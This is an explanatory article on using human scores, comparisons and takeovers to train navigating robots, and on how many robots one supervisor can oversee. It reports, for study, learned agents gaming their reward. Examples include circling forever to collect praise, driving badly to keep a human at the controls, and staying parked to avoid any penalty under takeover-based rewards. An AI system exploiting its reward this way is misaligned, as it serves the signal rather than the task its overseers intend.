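# Human feedback in reinforcement learning for navigation, and the limits of supervisor attention

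## How people teach and supervise robots that navigate

Robot navigation means moving a robot from one place to another without hitting anything or getting in people's way. Engineers can write the rules by hand or let the robot learn. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries an action, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. People get involved when nobody can write a good formula for that number, or when trial and error would be too slow or too dangerous. A person may then score what the robot does, compare two of its routes, take over its controls or answer its questions. Each of these takes human attention, which is often scarcer than robot time.

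### A robot on a busy pavement

A delivery robot might have to cross a busy pavement to reach a shop door. Several times a second, its sensors supply an *observation* made up of camera images, distances to nearby objects and the direction of the door. The robot responds with an *action*, such as a forward speed and a rate of turn. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps each observation to an action. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a single number that might be positive when it reaches the door and negative when it bumps into somebody.

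Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which can mean passing up a reward now. The expected total from a given situation onward is that situation's *value*. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the standard definition. Written out for a policy π and a situation, or *state*, s, it is

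V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Squeezing between two walkers may earn the robot a reward for progress but leave it boxed in behind a pram, which is a state of low value. Later sections also use two related quantities. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected total if the robot takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better that action is than what the policy would do on average.

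The trouble starts with the reward. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot with a typical hand-written reward. The robot gains 1 for reaching its goal, loses 0.5 for hitting a person and loses 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. For each second it spends within a set discomfort distance of a person, it also loses 0.5 times the shortfall in metres. Further terms reward progress and smooth turning. Coming 20 centimetres too close to someone for one second therefore loses the robot 0.1, twice the penalty for hitting an obstacle.

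It is hard to tell whether reward values like these are right just by looking at them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks, one of which is to work out how much risk a reward function makes worthwhile. For the figures above, suppose that only reaching the goal and hitting a person count, that there is no discounting, and that a collision ends the run. Standing still scores 0. Setting off scores 1 if the robot reaches the goal, which happens with probability p, and −0.5 if it hits someone, so it beats standing still on average when p exceeds one third. A robot that could only stand still or set off would therefore gain by setting off even at almost a two-in-three risk of hitting somebody. The real robot can also wait for a gap, so this calculation does not predict its collision rate.

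Knox and colleagues give several reasons for the difficulty. How good a journey is depends on many things (progress, collisions, the law, the comfort of passengers and bystanders), and the people affected weigh them differently from place to place. The researchers found no work on how to measure whether a reward function serves those people's interests. Because the outcome is known only late, designers are also tempted to reward signs of good behaviour along the way. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 papers on learned driving did this. One example, a penalty for changing lanes, would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

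Politeness is harder still, because researchers do not agree on what it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists eight principles, including safety, comfort, legibility and politeness, but notes that the field has no settled definition of social navigation. In practice, designers keep adding reward terms. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) includes a term for yielding to a crossing pedestrian and penalizes collisions more heavily when the robot could have yielded. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) deducts 0.25 for breaking a keep-left convention and needs a separate rule for keep-right. Even penalties meant to encourage efficiency may work poorly in dense crowds, according to the survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025).

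### Six channels for a person's judgement

A bystander can often see that the robot has cut someone off without being able to write a formula that defines this. A *feedback channel* carries that kind of judgement to the learner. The table draws on the survey by Zhang and colleagues and on *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022).

| Channel | What the person does | What one signal tells the learner | Continuous watching? |
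| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores (evaluative feedback) | Watches the robot and marks its behaviour good, bad or with a number | How good the recent behaviour was, but not what would have been better | Yes, when scoring live |
| Comparisons (preferences) | Watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better | As little as one bit, about the whole of both stretches | No; recordings will do, but the person must watch both |
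| Takeovers | Replaces the robot's actions with their own | A usable action at every step, and the fact that help was necessary | Yes, unless the robot calls for help |
| Disengagements | Switches the autonomy off | That things were going wrong at this moment | Yes |
| Answers to the robot's questions | Reads the situation and replies | Anything from yes or no to the right action, depending on the question | No, but the person must be reachable |
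| Passive signals (face, brain activity) | Reacts naturally in front of a camera or under electrodes | A noisy guess at approval or disapproval | Yes; without watching there is no reaction |

The rows show a trade-off between information and effort. Celemin and colleagues point out that relative judgements, such as "this one is better", take less mental effort than absolute ones but also give the learner less information, so it may need more of them. Some mistakes are also harder to correct than others. If a teacher wrongly punishes an action, undoing the error can take many more scores, because a punishment does not identify the right action. A mistaken steering correction is easier to outweigh with good ones.

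Zhang and colleagues describe a method that asks people to compare clips one or two seconds long and needs feedback on as little as 1% of the learner's actions. They add that watching two clips may take more time or thought than the small number of answers suggests. This matters for our robot because two seconds of video rarely show whether a whole crossing was polite, so people would need to compare longer clips. Five hundred comparisons between 20-second crossings, watched one after the other, would take more than five and a half hours and could yield as little as 500 bits.

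Sometimes no person gives the feedback. *SPLC* (2026) trains a crowd-navigating robot on preferences but generates the labels automatically from three fixed criteria, partly because human annotators are subjective. This saves all the labelling time but brings back the original problem, because somebody has to write the criteria.

### Who decides when to step in

Takeovers can be *human-gated*, where the person watches and decides when to step in, or *robot-gated*, where the robot decides when to ask. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) models each as a binary switch. The human's switch depends on the state, the robot's intended action and the action the person would have taken, while the robot's switch depends only on the first two. Comparing the two actions would reveal a mistake, but the robot doesn't have the person's action, so a robot-gated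 method has to estimate that action or use a substitute, such as how unfamiliar the scene is. Once the person is driving, both actions are available, and a separate rule can compare them to determine when to hand control back.

A human-gated supervisor can catch errors that the robot cannot detect, but must monitor the robot constantly. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), which presents a robot-gated method, argues that this becomes impractical when a few people must oversee many robots. Robot-gating frees the person to do something else but relies on the robot to request help. The robot sends no request if it misses the danger, and when it does send one, the person needs time to respond. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the robot can pause its task in the meantime. An arm folding cloth can pause, but a delivery robot that stops in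 the middle of a crowd becomes an obstacle.

Human help also serves different purposes at different stages. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide human involvement into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. During learning, a person takes over to teach the robot, and the takeover is worthwhile if the robot later needs fewer of them. During deployment, help lets the robot finish its task, such as delivering a parcel, and the robot may learn nothing from it if the developers have frozen its policy. *Remote assistance*, in which a distant person advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself, belongs to deployment.

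A success rate means little unless we know whether a person was available to help. In the ThriftyDAgger experiments, a simulated arm had to thread a ring over a peg. A policy trained with SafeDAgger, an older robot-gated method, succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts on its own and in 17 of 20 with human help.

### Measuring what supervision costs

The simplest measure is *hands-on steps*, the time steps in which the person controls the robot. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) notes that fewer actions can reflect an early failure, so a low count is not always good. *Watched steps* include all the time in which the person must pay attention, whether or not they act. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, describe an operator who distrusts a robot's distance sensor and watches the robot as it drives itself, which leaves the operator unable to do anything else.

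Every *switch of attention* has its own price, because the person must drop one job, find the controls and work out what is happening. Hoque and colleagues, in the LazyDAgger paper, define the burden on the supervisor as

B = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches in either direction, L is the time each one takes and D is the number of hands-on steps. Ten takeovers of two steps each give 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten steps give 4L + 20. The hands-on time is the same, yet if a switch takes as long as five steps, the burdens are 120 and 40.

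*Second-task performance* measures the attention an operator has left over while supervising a robot. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine an operator who guides a robot while counting bullfinches in the trees. If the count rises and the robot arrives no later, the robot is demanding less attention. In the ThriftyDAgger user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between requests for help. They found 33 pairs on average with ThriftyDAgger and about 18 with SafeDAgger. With the human-gated method, they did not play because they were told to watch the robots continuously.

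The *NASA-TLX* (Task Load Index) questionnaire asks people how demanding a task felt. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, people also weight the scales by choosing, from each of 15 pairs, the one that contributed more to their workload. Many researchers leave out the weights, which can change the score. When Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) gave the full version to seven people in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, the same ratings averaged 65 with the weights and 52 without them. People also fill in the questionnaire only after the task, as *Synthetic TLX* (2026) points out, so a dull half-hour that included ten bad seconds gets a single score.

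*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively at once. One way to find it is to add robots until the team stops getting more done.

These measures can give different answers about which of two methods needs less supervision. Suppose our delivery robot makes a trip of 1,000 steps. Under human-gated method A, a supervisor watches the whole trip and drives for 30 steps. Under robot-gated method B, the robot calls four times, and each time the supervisor spends 10 steps looking around and 20 steps driving. Method A has fewer hands-on steps (30 versus 80), but method B has fewer watched steps (120 versus 1,000). A paper that reported only hands-on steps would recommend method A, even though it occupies a supervisor for the entire trip.

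Published results contain similar reversals. While learning the ring-and-peg task, SafeDAgger required 3.9 takeovers and 20 hands-on steps per successful attempt, and ThriftyDAgger required 0.9 takeovers and 44 hands-on steps. By the formula above, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if a switch takes longer than about four steps. How long a switch takes a person has to be measured with people, but LazyDAgger's tests on simulated walking and running robots used a previously trained policy as the supervisor. The tests soundly establish that LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on average, but whether a person would have found the work easier has to be inferred.

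### What each kind of evidence can establish

It is possible to prove that a learning method will arrive at a good policy if its assumptions hold. The assumptions about people are the weakest, because a proof cannot establish what people mean by the scores they give. Zhang and colleagues describe tests with artificial feedback in which methods that learn from scores converged or failed depending on whether the scores' meaning matched the method's assumptions.

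Simulation lets researchers repeat the same crossing thousands of times and change one thing at a time. Olsen and Wood chose it because a physical version of their study would have needed 15 robots with identical controls. However, the results are established only for the simulated crowd. Van Der Meer and colleagues made their robot invisible to pedestrians during training so that it would learn to take full responsibility for avoiding them. *RANGER* (2026), which also trains a robot to move among people, acknowledges that its simulated pedestrians do not fully respond to the robot. Such training leaves out much of the negotiation that happens when a person and a robot both slow down to see who will go first. Simulating the supervisor also leaves out boredom and lapses in attention.

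Only experiments with people can measure boredom, frustration and slow reactions. These experiments tend to be small and short. The ThriftyDAgger study had ten participants and ran each method for 350 time steps, so it reveals little about how people perform six hours into a shift. Experiments on physical robots add real sensors, delays and contact, but usually include few attempts. On a surgical robot that routes a cable around pegs, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded without human help in 12 of 15 attempts and the human-gated policy in 10 of 15, a difference that chance could easily produce.

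Records from commercial service cover longer distances and more rare events than any experiment can, and they involve paid staff and an indifferent public. But they have no comparison group. If a fleet's disengagements fall by half, the cause may be a better policy, easier streets or a new instruction to staff about when to switch off the autonomy. The records can show how much help a fleet used, if the company explains how it counted, but they seldom show which feedback channel improved the robots.

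## How scores, comparisons and takeovers become training signals

A supervisor gives feedback by pressing a button, choosing between two recordings or turning the steering wheel. A learning algorithm can use this feedback only after it is converted into a quantity, such as a reward to increase or an error to reduce. Every rule for making that conversion assumes something about what the supervisor meant. If the assumption is wrong, the robot can learn something nobody intended even when the algorithm works perfectly.

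### Praise as ordinary reward

The obvious approach is to feed the scores to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm as its reward. Suppose that our delivery robot is in a wide corridor, five squares from the door where its run ends. The supervisor gives +1 for every step towards the door and 0 for any other step. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving straight there earns

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9

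The robot can also drive in a small circle: one square forward, one sideways, one back and one sideways again. That earns praise on every fourth step and never ends:

1 + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 25.4

An algorithm that maximizes total reward will therefore prefer circling to reaching the door. Penalizing backward steps fixes this only if the supervisor does it consistently. If every backward step gets a penalty of 1, circling is worth about 0.5 and the robot heads for the door. If the supervisor notices every forward step but misses one backward step in five, circling is worth about 5.5 and the robot goes back to circling.

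MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops *positive reward cycles* and describe them as a common result of treating people's scores as reward. The loops are likely because the scores tend to be positive, as Poole and Lee (2021) point out in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*. One remedy in their review is to let the task continue after the robot reaches its goal, so that arriving no longer ends the praise. If our robot restarted at the far end of the corridor after each arrival, driving straight would earn +1 at every step, or 100 in total, compared with 25.4 for circling.

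### TAMER: predict the score and act on it

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, avoids the loop by never adding scores up. It fits a model ĥ(s, a) that predicts the score a person would give to action a in situation s. When a score H arrives, the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the squared error

(H − ĥ(s, a))²

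The robot then takes whichever action has the highest predicted score:

π(s) = argmaxₐ ĥ(s, a)

In the corridor, the model soon predicts 1 for a forward step and 0 for everything else, so the robot drives to the door. The robot gains nothing by circling, because it compares only the predicted scores for its next action.

In effect, TAMER is reinforcement learning with a discount factor of zero, so the supervisor's scores must already take later consequences into account. If a supervisor praises the robot for squeezing between two walkers, it will learn to squeeze through every time, even where this leaves it boxed in.

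Scores also arrive late, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. TAMER spreads each score over the recent actions that might have prompted it. An action's share of the credit is the probability that the person's delay falls between the time since the action ended and the time since it began. Suppose that the robot chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds, that all delays from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds are equally likely, and that a score arrives at 10.0 seconds. The actions that began at 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6 seconds each get a third of the credit, and the one that began at 9.8 gets none. The error becomes

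H − Σₖ cₖ ĥ(sₖ, aₖ)

where cₖ is the share of the k-th recent action. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds would spread the same score over about 18 actions. The assumed delays matter in practice: Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER, a neural-network version, learned an Atari bowling game well with one distribution of delays and badly with another.

TAMER also assumes that an action deserves the same score however good the robot has become. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case where this assumption fails. They taught a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large score, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it with a single press, and it drove off. Suppose, for illustration, that the model predicted 5 for staying and 3 for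 moving. The single press was a smaller reward than the robot had received in training, and it gave staying a new target of 1. As the prediction for staying fell towards 1, it passed below 3, leaving moving with the higher predicted score.

### COACH: the score as an advantage

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the alternative that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, treats a score as an estimate of the action's advantage over the current policy's average. No model of the person stands in between. The score adjusts the policy directly:

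Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, α is a step size, f is the score, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in situation s. A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and no score leaves the policy unchanged. In the ball-and-cylinder case, even a small reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

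Suppose a robot meets a pedestrian head-on, and that pushing on has a value of 0, stopping a value of 5 and going round a value of 8, assuming the robot behaves well afterwards. While the robot nearly always pushes on, the average value of its actions is about 0 and stopping has an advantage of +5, so the supervisor should praise stopping. Once the robot nearly always goes round, the average is about 8 and stopping has an advantage of −3, so the supervisor should mark it down. Going round now has an advantage near 0 and needs no further praise. A supervisor who scores this way can give less feedback as the robot improves, without having to announce that training is over.

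If people's scores equal the advantage on average, COACH's update is the standard *policy gradient*, which moves the policy in the direction that raises its expected total reward fastest. MacGlashan and colleagues use this to prove that the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The proof also covers scores that equal the action value, because subtracting the same number from every action's score in a given situation does not change the average update.

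This assumption is demanding because a person would have to know the robot's policy and its long-run consequences to supply true advantages, and a real supervisor can only watch and estimate. However, MacGlashan and colleagues found in an online experiment that people's scores shift with the learner's recent behaviour. COACH also works fairly well with people who score the way TAMER assumes, because if an action always gets the same score, the average update still pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring action in each situation.

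On a moving robot, COACH applies each score to what the robot was doing a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a fading record of earlier actions, called an *eligibility trace*, so that a score can affect those actions too. In MacGlashan and colleagues' robot, the effect of an ordinary score halved with about every half-second further back in time. A +4 score used a trace that took nearly four minutes to halve, which let the trainer reward a whole manoeuvre at once. The trainer therefore has to judge both how good the behaviour was and how much of it the score should cover.

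### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn preferences into a reward comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that a reward function assigns a number to every step, and let R(A) and R(B) be the totals for clips A and B. The model sets the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

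Equal totals give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%.

Training adjusts the reward function to make the person's actual choices more probable. Suppose one clip shows our robot crossing the pavement quickly but brushing past a child, and the other shows it waiting. The current reward function gives the fast crossing a total of 3 and the patient one 2, so the model predicts a 27% chance that the person will prefer the patient one. If the person does prefer it, the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, is 1.31. Training then raises the patient crossing's total and lowers the other's. If the totals were reversed, the loss would be only 0.31 and the correction about a third as strong. Once the reward function predicts the choices well, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm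 trains the policy on it. This stage needs no more human time, but it needs plenty of robot or simulator time.

However much thought goes into it, a choice between two clips cannot carry more than one *bit*, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the learner expects the person to choose A with probability p, the uncertainty that the answer removes is at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

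This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half, so identifying one reward function among 1,000 equally likely candidates takes at least ten comparisons, even with perfect answers and perfectly chosen clips. Real answers carry less information. Suppose the learner knows that two clips differ by 1 but not which is better. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks the better one only 73% of the time, so the answer carries about 0.16 bits, and at least six such answers would be needed to match a reliable one.

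A takeover can provide much more information. If a person chooses among eight steering angles five times a second, ten seconds of driving could in principle provide 150 bits. The actual amount is much lower because each choice mostly resembles the last, but it can still be far more than a comparison provides, even one that takes longer to watch.

The formula makes strong assumptions about the person. It treats a clip's quality as the sum of the rewards for its steps, so enough smooth driving can cancel out a near miss, whereas a supervisor might judge the whole crossing by its worst second. It also doesn't distinguish strong preferences from consistent ones. Somebody who slightly prefers the patient crossing but picks it every time will push the learned difference in reward as high as somebody who finds the fast crossing appalling. If half the supervisors care about speed and half about politeness,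 each crossing will be chosen near 50% of the time, and the reward function will rate the two as equally good, though neither group thinks they are.

Comparisons between clips with the same number of steps can't reveal whether the learned reward is too high throughout, because adding 1 to the reward for every step leaves the difference between the clips unchanged. In training, however, an extra point per step makes long journeys more valuable than short ones, so the robot can again learn to circle. Designers have to set the zero point in some other way, for example by comparing complete journeys of different lengths.

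### Why copying a driver can drift off course

When a person takes over, the learner receives actual actions, and the simplest thing to do with them is copy them. *Behaviour cloning* trains the policy to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimizing

−log π(aₕ | s)

summed over the recorded steps, where aₕ is the person's action. This can work well. Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that learned to fly along a forest trail from images that a hiker's cameras had recorded, labelled with the direction in which the hiker walked.

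The robot can fail in situations that never came up in the recordings. A careful driver stays in the middle of the corridor, so the recordings contain few views from beside the wall. If the robot drifts towards the wall, it has had little training for what it sees there, so it makes a worse mistake and drifts further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the share of steps on which the policy disagrees with the person in the situations the person encounters, let T be the length of the run, and let every step cost between 0 and 1. Then

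cost of the robot ≤ cost of the person + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.01 over a run of 100 steps, the policy could make 100 more mistakes than the person, one at every step. For example, suppose a policy always takes the wrong turn out of the depot but would make no other error on the person's route. Its average error rate on that route is exactly 1 in 100, yet after the first step it may never return to it.

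This is the worst case. Ross and colleagues cite a milder one, a sequence-prediction problem in which each error makes all later predictions wrong until a second error happens to cancel it. With the same figures, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if errors did not compound.

### DAgger: corrections where the robot goes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to collect the person's advice in the situations that the robot itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

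1. The person demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot drives with that policy, and the person labels each situation it encounters with the action they would have taken.
3. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the best policy on fresh test runs becomes the final one.

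After enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

cost of the robot ≤ cost of the person + uTε + a constant

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person drives perfectly from then on. If one mistake costs one unit and the person can recover at once, u is 1. An error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps then gives about 1 plus the constant, compared with 100 for cloning.

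The improvement depends on the robot being able to recover. Drifting towards a wall is easy to correct, but driving off a kerb may end the run, in which case u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The two error rates also measure different things. DAgger's ε is the error of the best single policy over all the situations the robot got into during training, including the awkward ones, and 0.01 may be harder to achieve there than in the middle of the corridor. The number of rounds the guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to uT.

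All this assumes that a person can give the right action in any situation, including ones they would never have got into, without feeling how the vehicle responds. That is difficult with a moving robot. HG-DAgger, a human-gated version, instead trains on the actions the person takes while driving. The quality of the corrections still limits how well the robot drives, because it will learn to steer too sharply if the person does.

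### When recordings are enough

DAgger needs the person back in every round, so it matters whether cloning is really as bad as the first bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it need not be. They considered a person who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that minimizes the logarithmic loss above over complete demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot's shortfall in total reward is at most

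8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the maximum total reward of a single run. If the maximum reward per step is 1, R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

The proof counts whole runs instead of steps. If the robot departs from the person's behaviour anywhere in a run, the proof treats the whole run as lost, a shortfall of at most R. The average shortfall per run is therefore at most R times the share of runs that contain a departure. The first demonstration rules out the policy that always takes the wrong turn out of the depot. A policy that goes wrong in one run in a thousand might match hundreds of demonstrations, but its average shortfall is at most a thousandth of R.

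The guarantee is loose. For 1,000 candidate policies, runs of 100 steps and a 5% chance of failure, it requires about 8,500 demonstrations to limit the shortfall to 1. More importantly, doubling the length of the runs only doubles the number of demonstrations required, rather than quadrupling it. Foster and colleagues also constructed a simple problem in which no method can beat this rate of growth, even if it can question the person throughout and single mistakes do little harm. So without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on cloning on every problem.

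The result holds when the learner's set of policies includes the person's own and when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does. For policies with separate parameters at each step, interaction can still help. If the person's actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² in the worst case. Supervisors on a busy pavement are likely to break these conditions. They may react to a glance that the robot's camera cannot pick up, so no policy available to the robot would match theirs, and they won't pass the same pedestrian in the same way twice. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice. Their robot-like test used a simulated walker with a trained policy as the expert, so it does not show how well cloning works with human demonstrators. The theory therefore leaves open whether a navigating robot needs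 live corrections or can learn from recordings alone.

### Proxy Value Propagation: learning from the rejected action

A takeover shows both what the person did and what the robot was about to do. Cloning and DAgger use only the person's action. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses both actions to build an action-value function without any reward.

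The robot drives while the person watches. When the person takes over, the system records the person's action aₕ and the action aₙ that the robot would have taken, but it sends only the person's action to the motors. The algorithm then trains its value network Q to give +1 to the person's action and −1 to the rejected one, by minimizing

(Q(s, aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aₙ) + 1)²

Predictive Preference Learning, a later method, instead treats the same pair as a preference for one action over the other.

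Most steps have no takeover and therefore no label. The second stage spreads the labelled values to them by *temporal-difference learning*, which adjusts the value of each step to match the discounted value of the best action at the next. With no reward in the formula, the error to minimize is

(Q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))²

where s′ is the situation that followed. Suppose that the robot is driving down the corridor and the supervisor takes over at square 5 to steer left around a bin. Steering left at square 5 gets a value of +1 and going straight gets −1. With γ at 0.9, the step from square 4 to square 5 gets 0.9, the step before that gets 0.81, and so on back along the corridor. The policy then learns to choose the actions with the highest values. Each training batch draws equally on takeovers and on the robot's own driving, since takeovers become rare as the robot improves and would otherwise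 be swamped.

Peng and colleagues explain why treating the +1 and −1 as ordinary rewards fails. The algorithm can use a reward only for an action that was carried out, because it also needs a record of what happened next. The robot never carried out the rejected action, so the −1 can't be used. Only the +1 for the person's driving remains, and the robot can collect more of it by driving badly enough to keep the person at the wheel. In their preliminary test of this version, the policy learned nothing useful, however much the person helped.

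Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, add an imitation term. Their version, PVP4Real, which they used to train two physical robots within 15 minutes, chooses the policy that maximizes

Q(s, π(s)) + log π(aₕ | s)

with the second term applying only to takeovers. The term keeps the policy close to actions the person has taken. Without it, a policy that simply seeks high values can exploit errors in the network. If a 20-degree turn has the label +1 and going straight has −1, a half-trained network might give a 60-degree turn an even higher value, although nobody has ever tried one. The imitation term pulls the policy back towards 20 degrees.

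Both versions assume that the person's actions are good and that the person is paying attention. For the original method, Peng and colleagues prove a bound that shows what happens when these assumptions slip. Let m be the chance, at each step, that the robot does something undesirable and the person lets it pass. Let b be the chance that the person's own action is undesirable, and t the share of steps in which the person drives. The expected number of undesirable actions during training, with later ones discounted, is at most

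(m + b·t) / (1 − γ)

With m at 0.01, b at 0.02, t at 0.3 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 1.6. Doubling the person's own error rate raises it to 2.2, while doubling the missed takeovers raises it to 2.6. As long as the person drives less than half the time, inattention weakens the guarantee more than the same proportional increase in clumsiness. The bound covers the person and robot together during training and does not limit what the robot will do once it drives alone.

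### RLIF: the takeover as a penalty

A supervisor may know that something is wrong without knowing how to fix it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, although avoiding the situation would be much better.

RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy to avoid takeovers. The person's corrections go into the data as further experience, but the robot is not explicitly trained to copy them.

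The difference from Proxy Value Propagation shows up in our corridor if people sometimes step out of a doorway just past square 5. The robot drives fast from square 4 to square 5, and the supervisor takes over there and brakes hard. With γ at 0.9, and with no further takeovers, the two rules assign these values:

| Action | Proxy Value Propagation | RLIF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving fast from square 4 to square 5 | +0.9 | −1 |
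| Braking hard at square 5, as the person did | +1 | 0 |
| Driving on at square 5, as the robot intended | −1 | No data, because it never happened |

Proxy Value Propagation gives the approach a high value because it leads to a place where the person demonstrated the right action, so the robot learns to arrive fast and brake hard. RLIF treats the approach as the mistake, so the robot learns to slow down or move over at square 4. However, RLIF makes less use of a skilful correction than Proxy Value Propagation does.

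RLIF's weaker demand on the person's driving comes with a stronger one on their timing. Luo and colleagues model a supervisor who has two separate abilities: driving, and judging how good an action is. When the supervisor judges their own action to be better than the robot's by more than a margin, they take over with a high probability, such as 95%. Otherwise they take over with the remaining 5%. Under this model, and assuming that the supervisor would have no cause to take over from themselves, the robot's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

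the smaller of (V* − V_judge) and (V* − V_driver), plus an error term

where V* is the value of the best policy, V_driver is the value of the person's own driving, and V_judge is the value of driving according to their judgement. For DAgger, the corresponding bound contains only V* − V_driver and the same kind of error term. If the best policy is worth 10, the person's judgement 9 and their driving 6, RLIF's bound is 1 plus the error term and DAgger's is 4 plus the error term. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. Strictly, the comparison shows only that RLIF has the better worst-case guarantee, since a method can do much better than its bound.

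Their simulated tests support the emphasis on timing. In one, a robotic hand rotated a pen under a deliberately poor simulated supervisor, which scored about 10 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. RLIF scored 64 and HG-DAgger 29, but RLIF's score fell to 28 when takeovers came at random moments. The task was not navigation and the supervisor was a program, but the drop is consistent with RLIF learning mainly from the moment of takeover.

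Attention lapses therefore damage RLIF's training signal directly. The highest reward is zero, so when a supervisor looks away for ten seconds, the robot earns the maximum reward for whatever it does. Under COACH, ten seconds without feedback would change nothing. If the supervisor takes over only to prevent collisions, a parked robot earns the maximum indefinitely because it never collides. To teach the robot to make deliveries, the supervisor also has to take over when it makes too little progress.

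## How many robots one person can supervise

The training methods above assume that a supervisor can attend to a robot whenever it matters. When one person supervises a fleet, a robot may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed that it is stuck. The number of robots a person can supervise therefore depends on how often each one needs help, how long the help takes and how much harm waiting does.

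### Fan-out

The usual starting point is a formula from Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long, on average, the person needs to bring it back to its best. For identical robots doing independent jobs, the most that one person can manage is

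fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose our delivery robot runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. In those 10 minutes the supervisor can help 20 other robots, so one person can supervise 21 in all.

Olsen and Wood had earlier calculated the number of robots by dividing *activity time*, the time a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time. If the robot stands still while the supervisor helps it, its activity time is 10 minutes and the result is 20 robots. If it keeps moving, the result is 21. The two formulas differ only in whether they include the robot that is getting help.

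Neglect time is hard to measure because it depends on the surroundings and on the person. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. This overestimated how long people left the robots alone. People redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end, gave them short trips because they did not trust them with long ones, and kept watching after giving a command. A company that estimated neglect time from its robots' logs alone could overestimate it for the same reasons.

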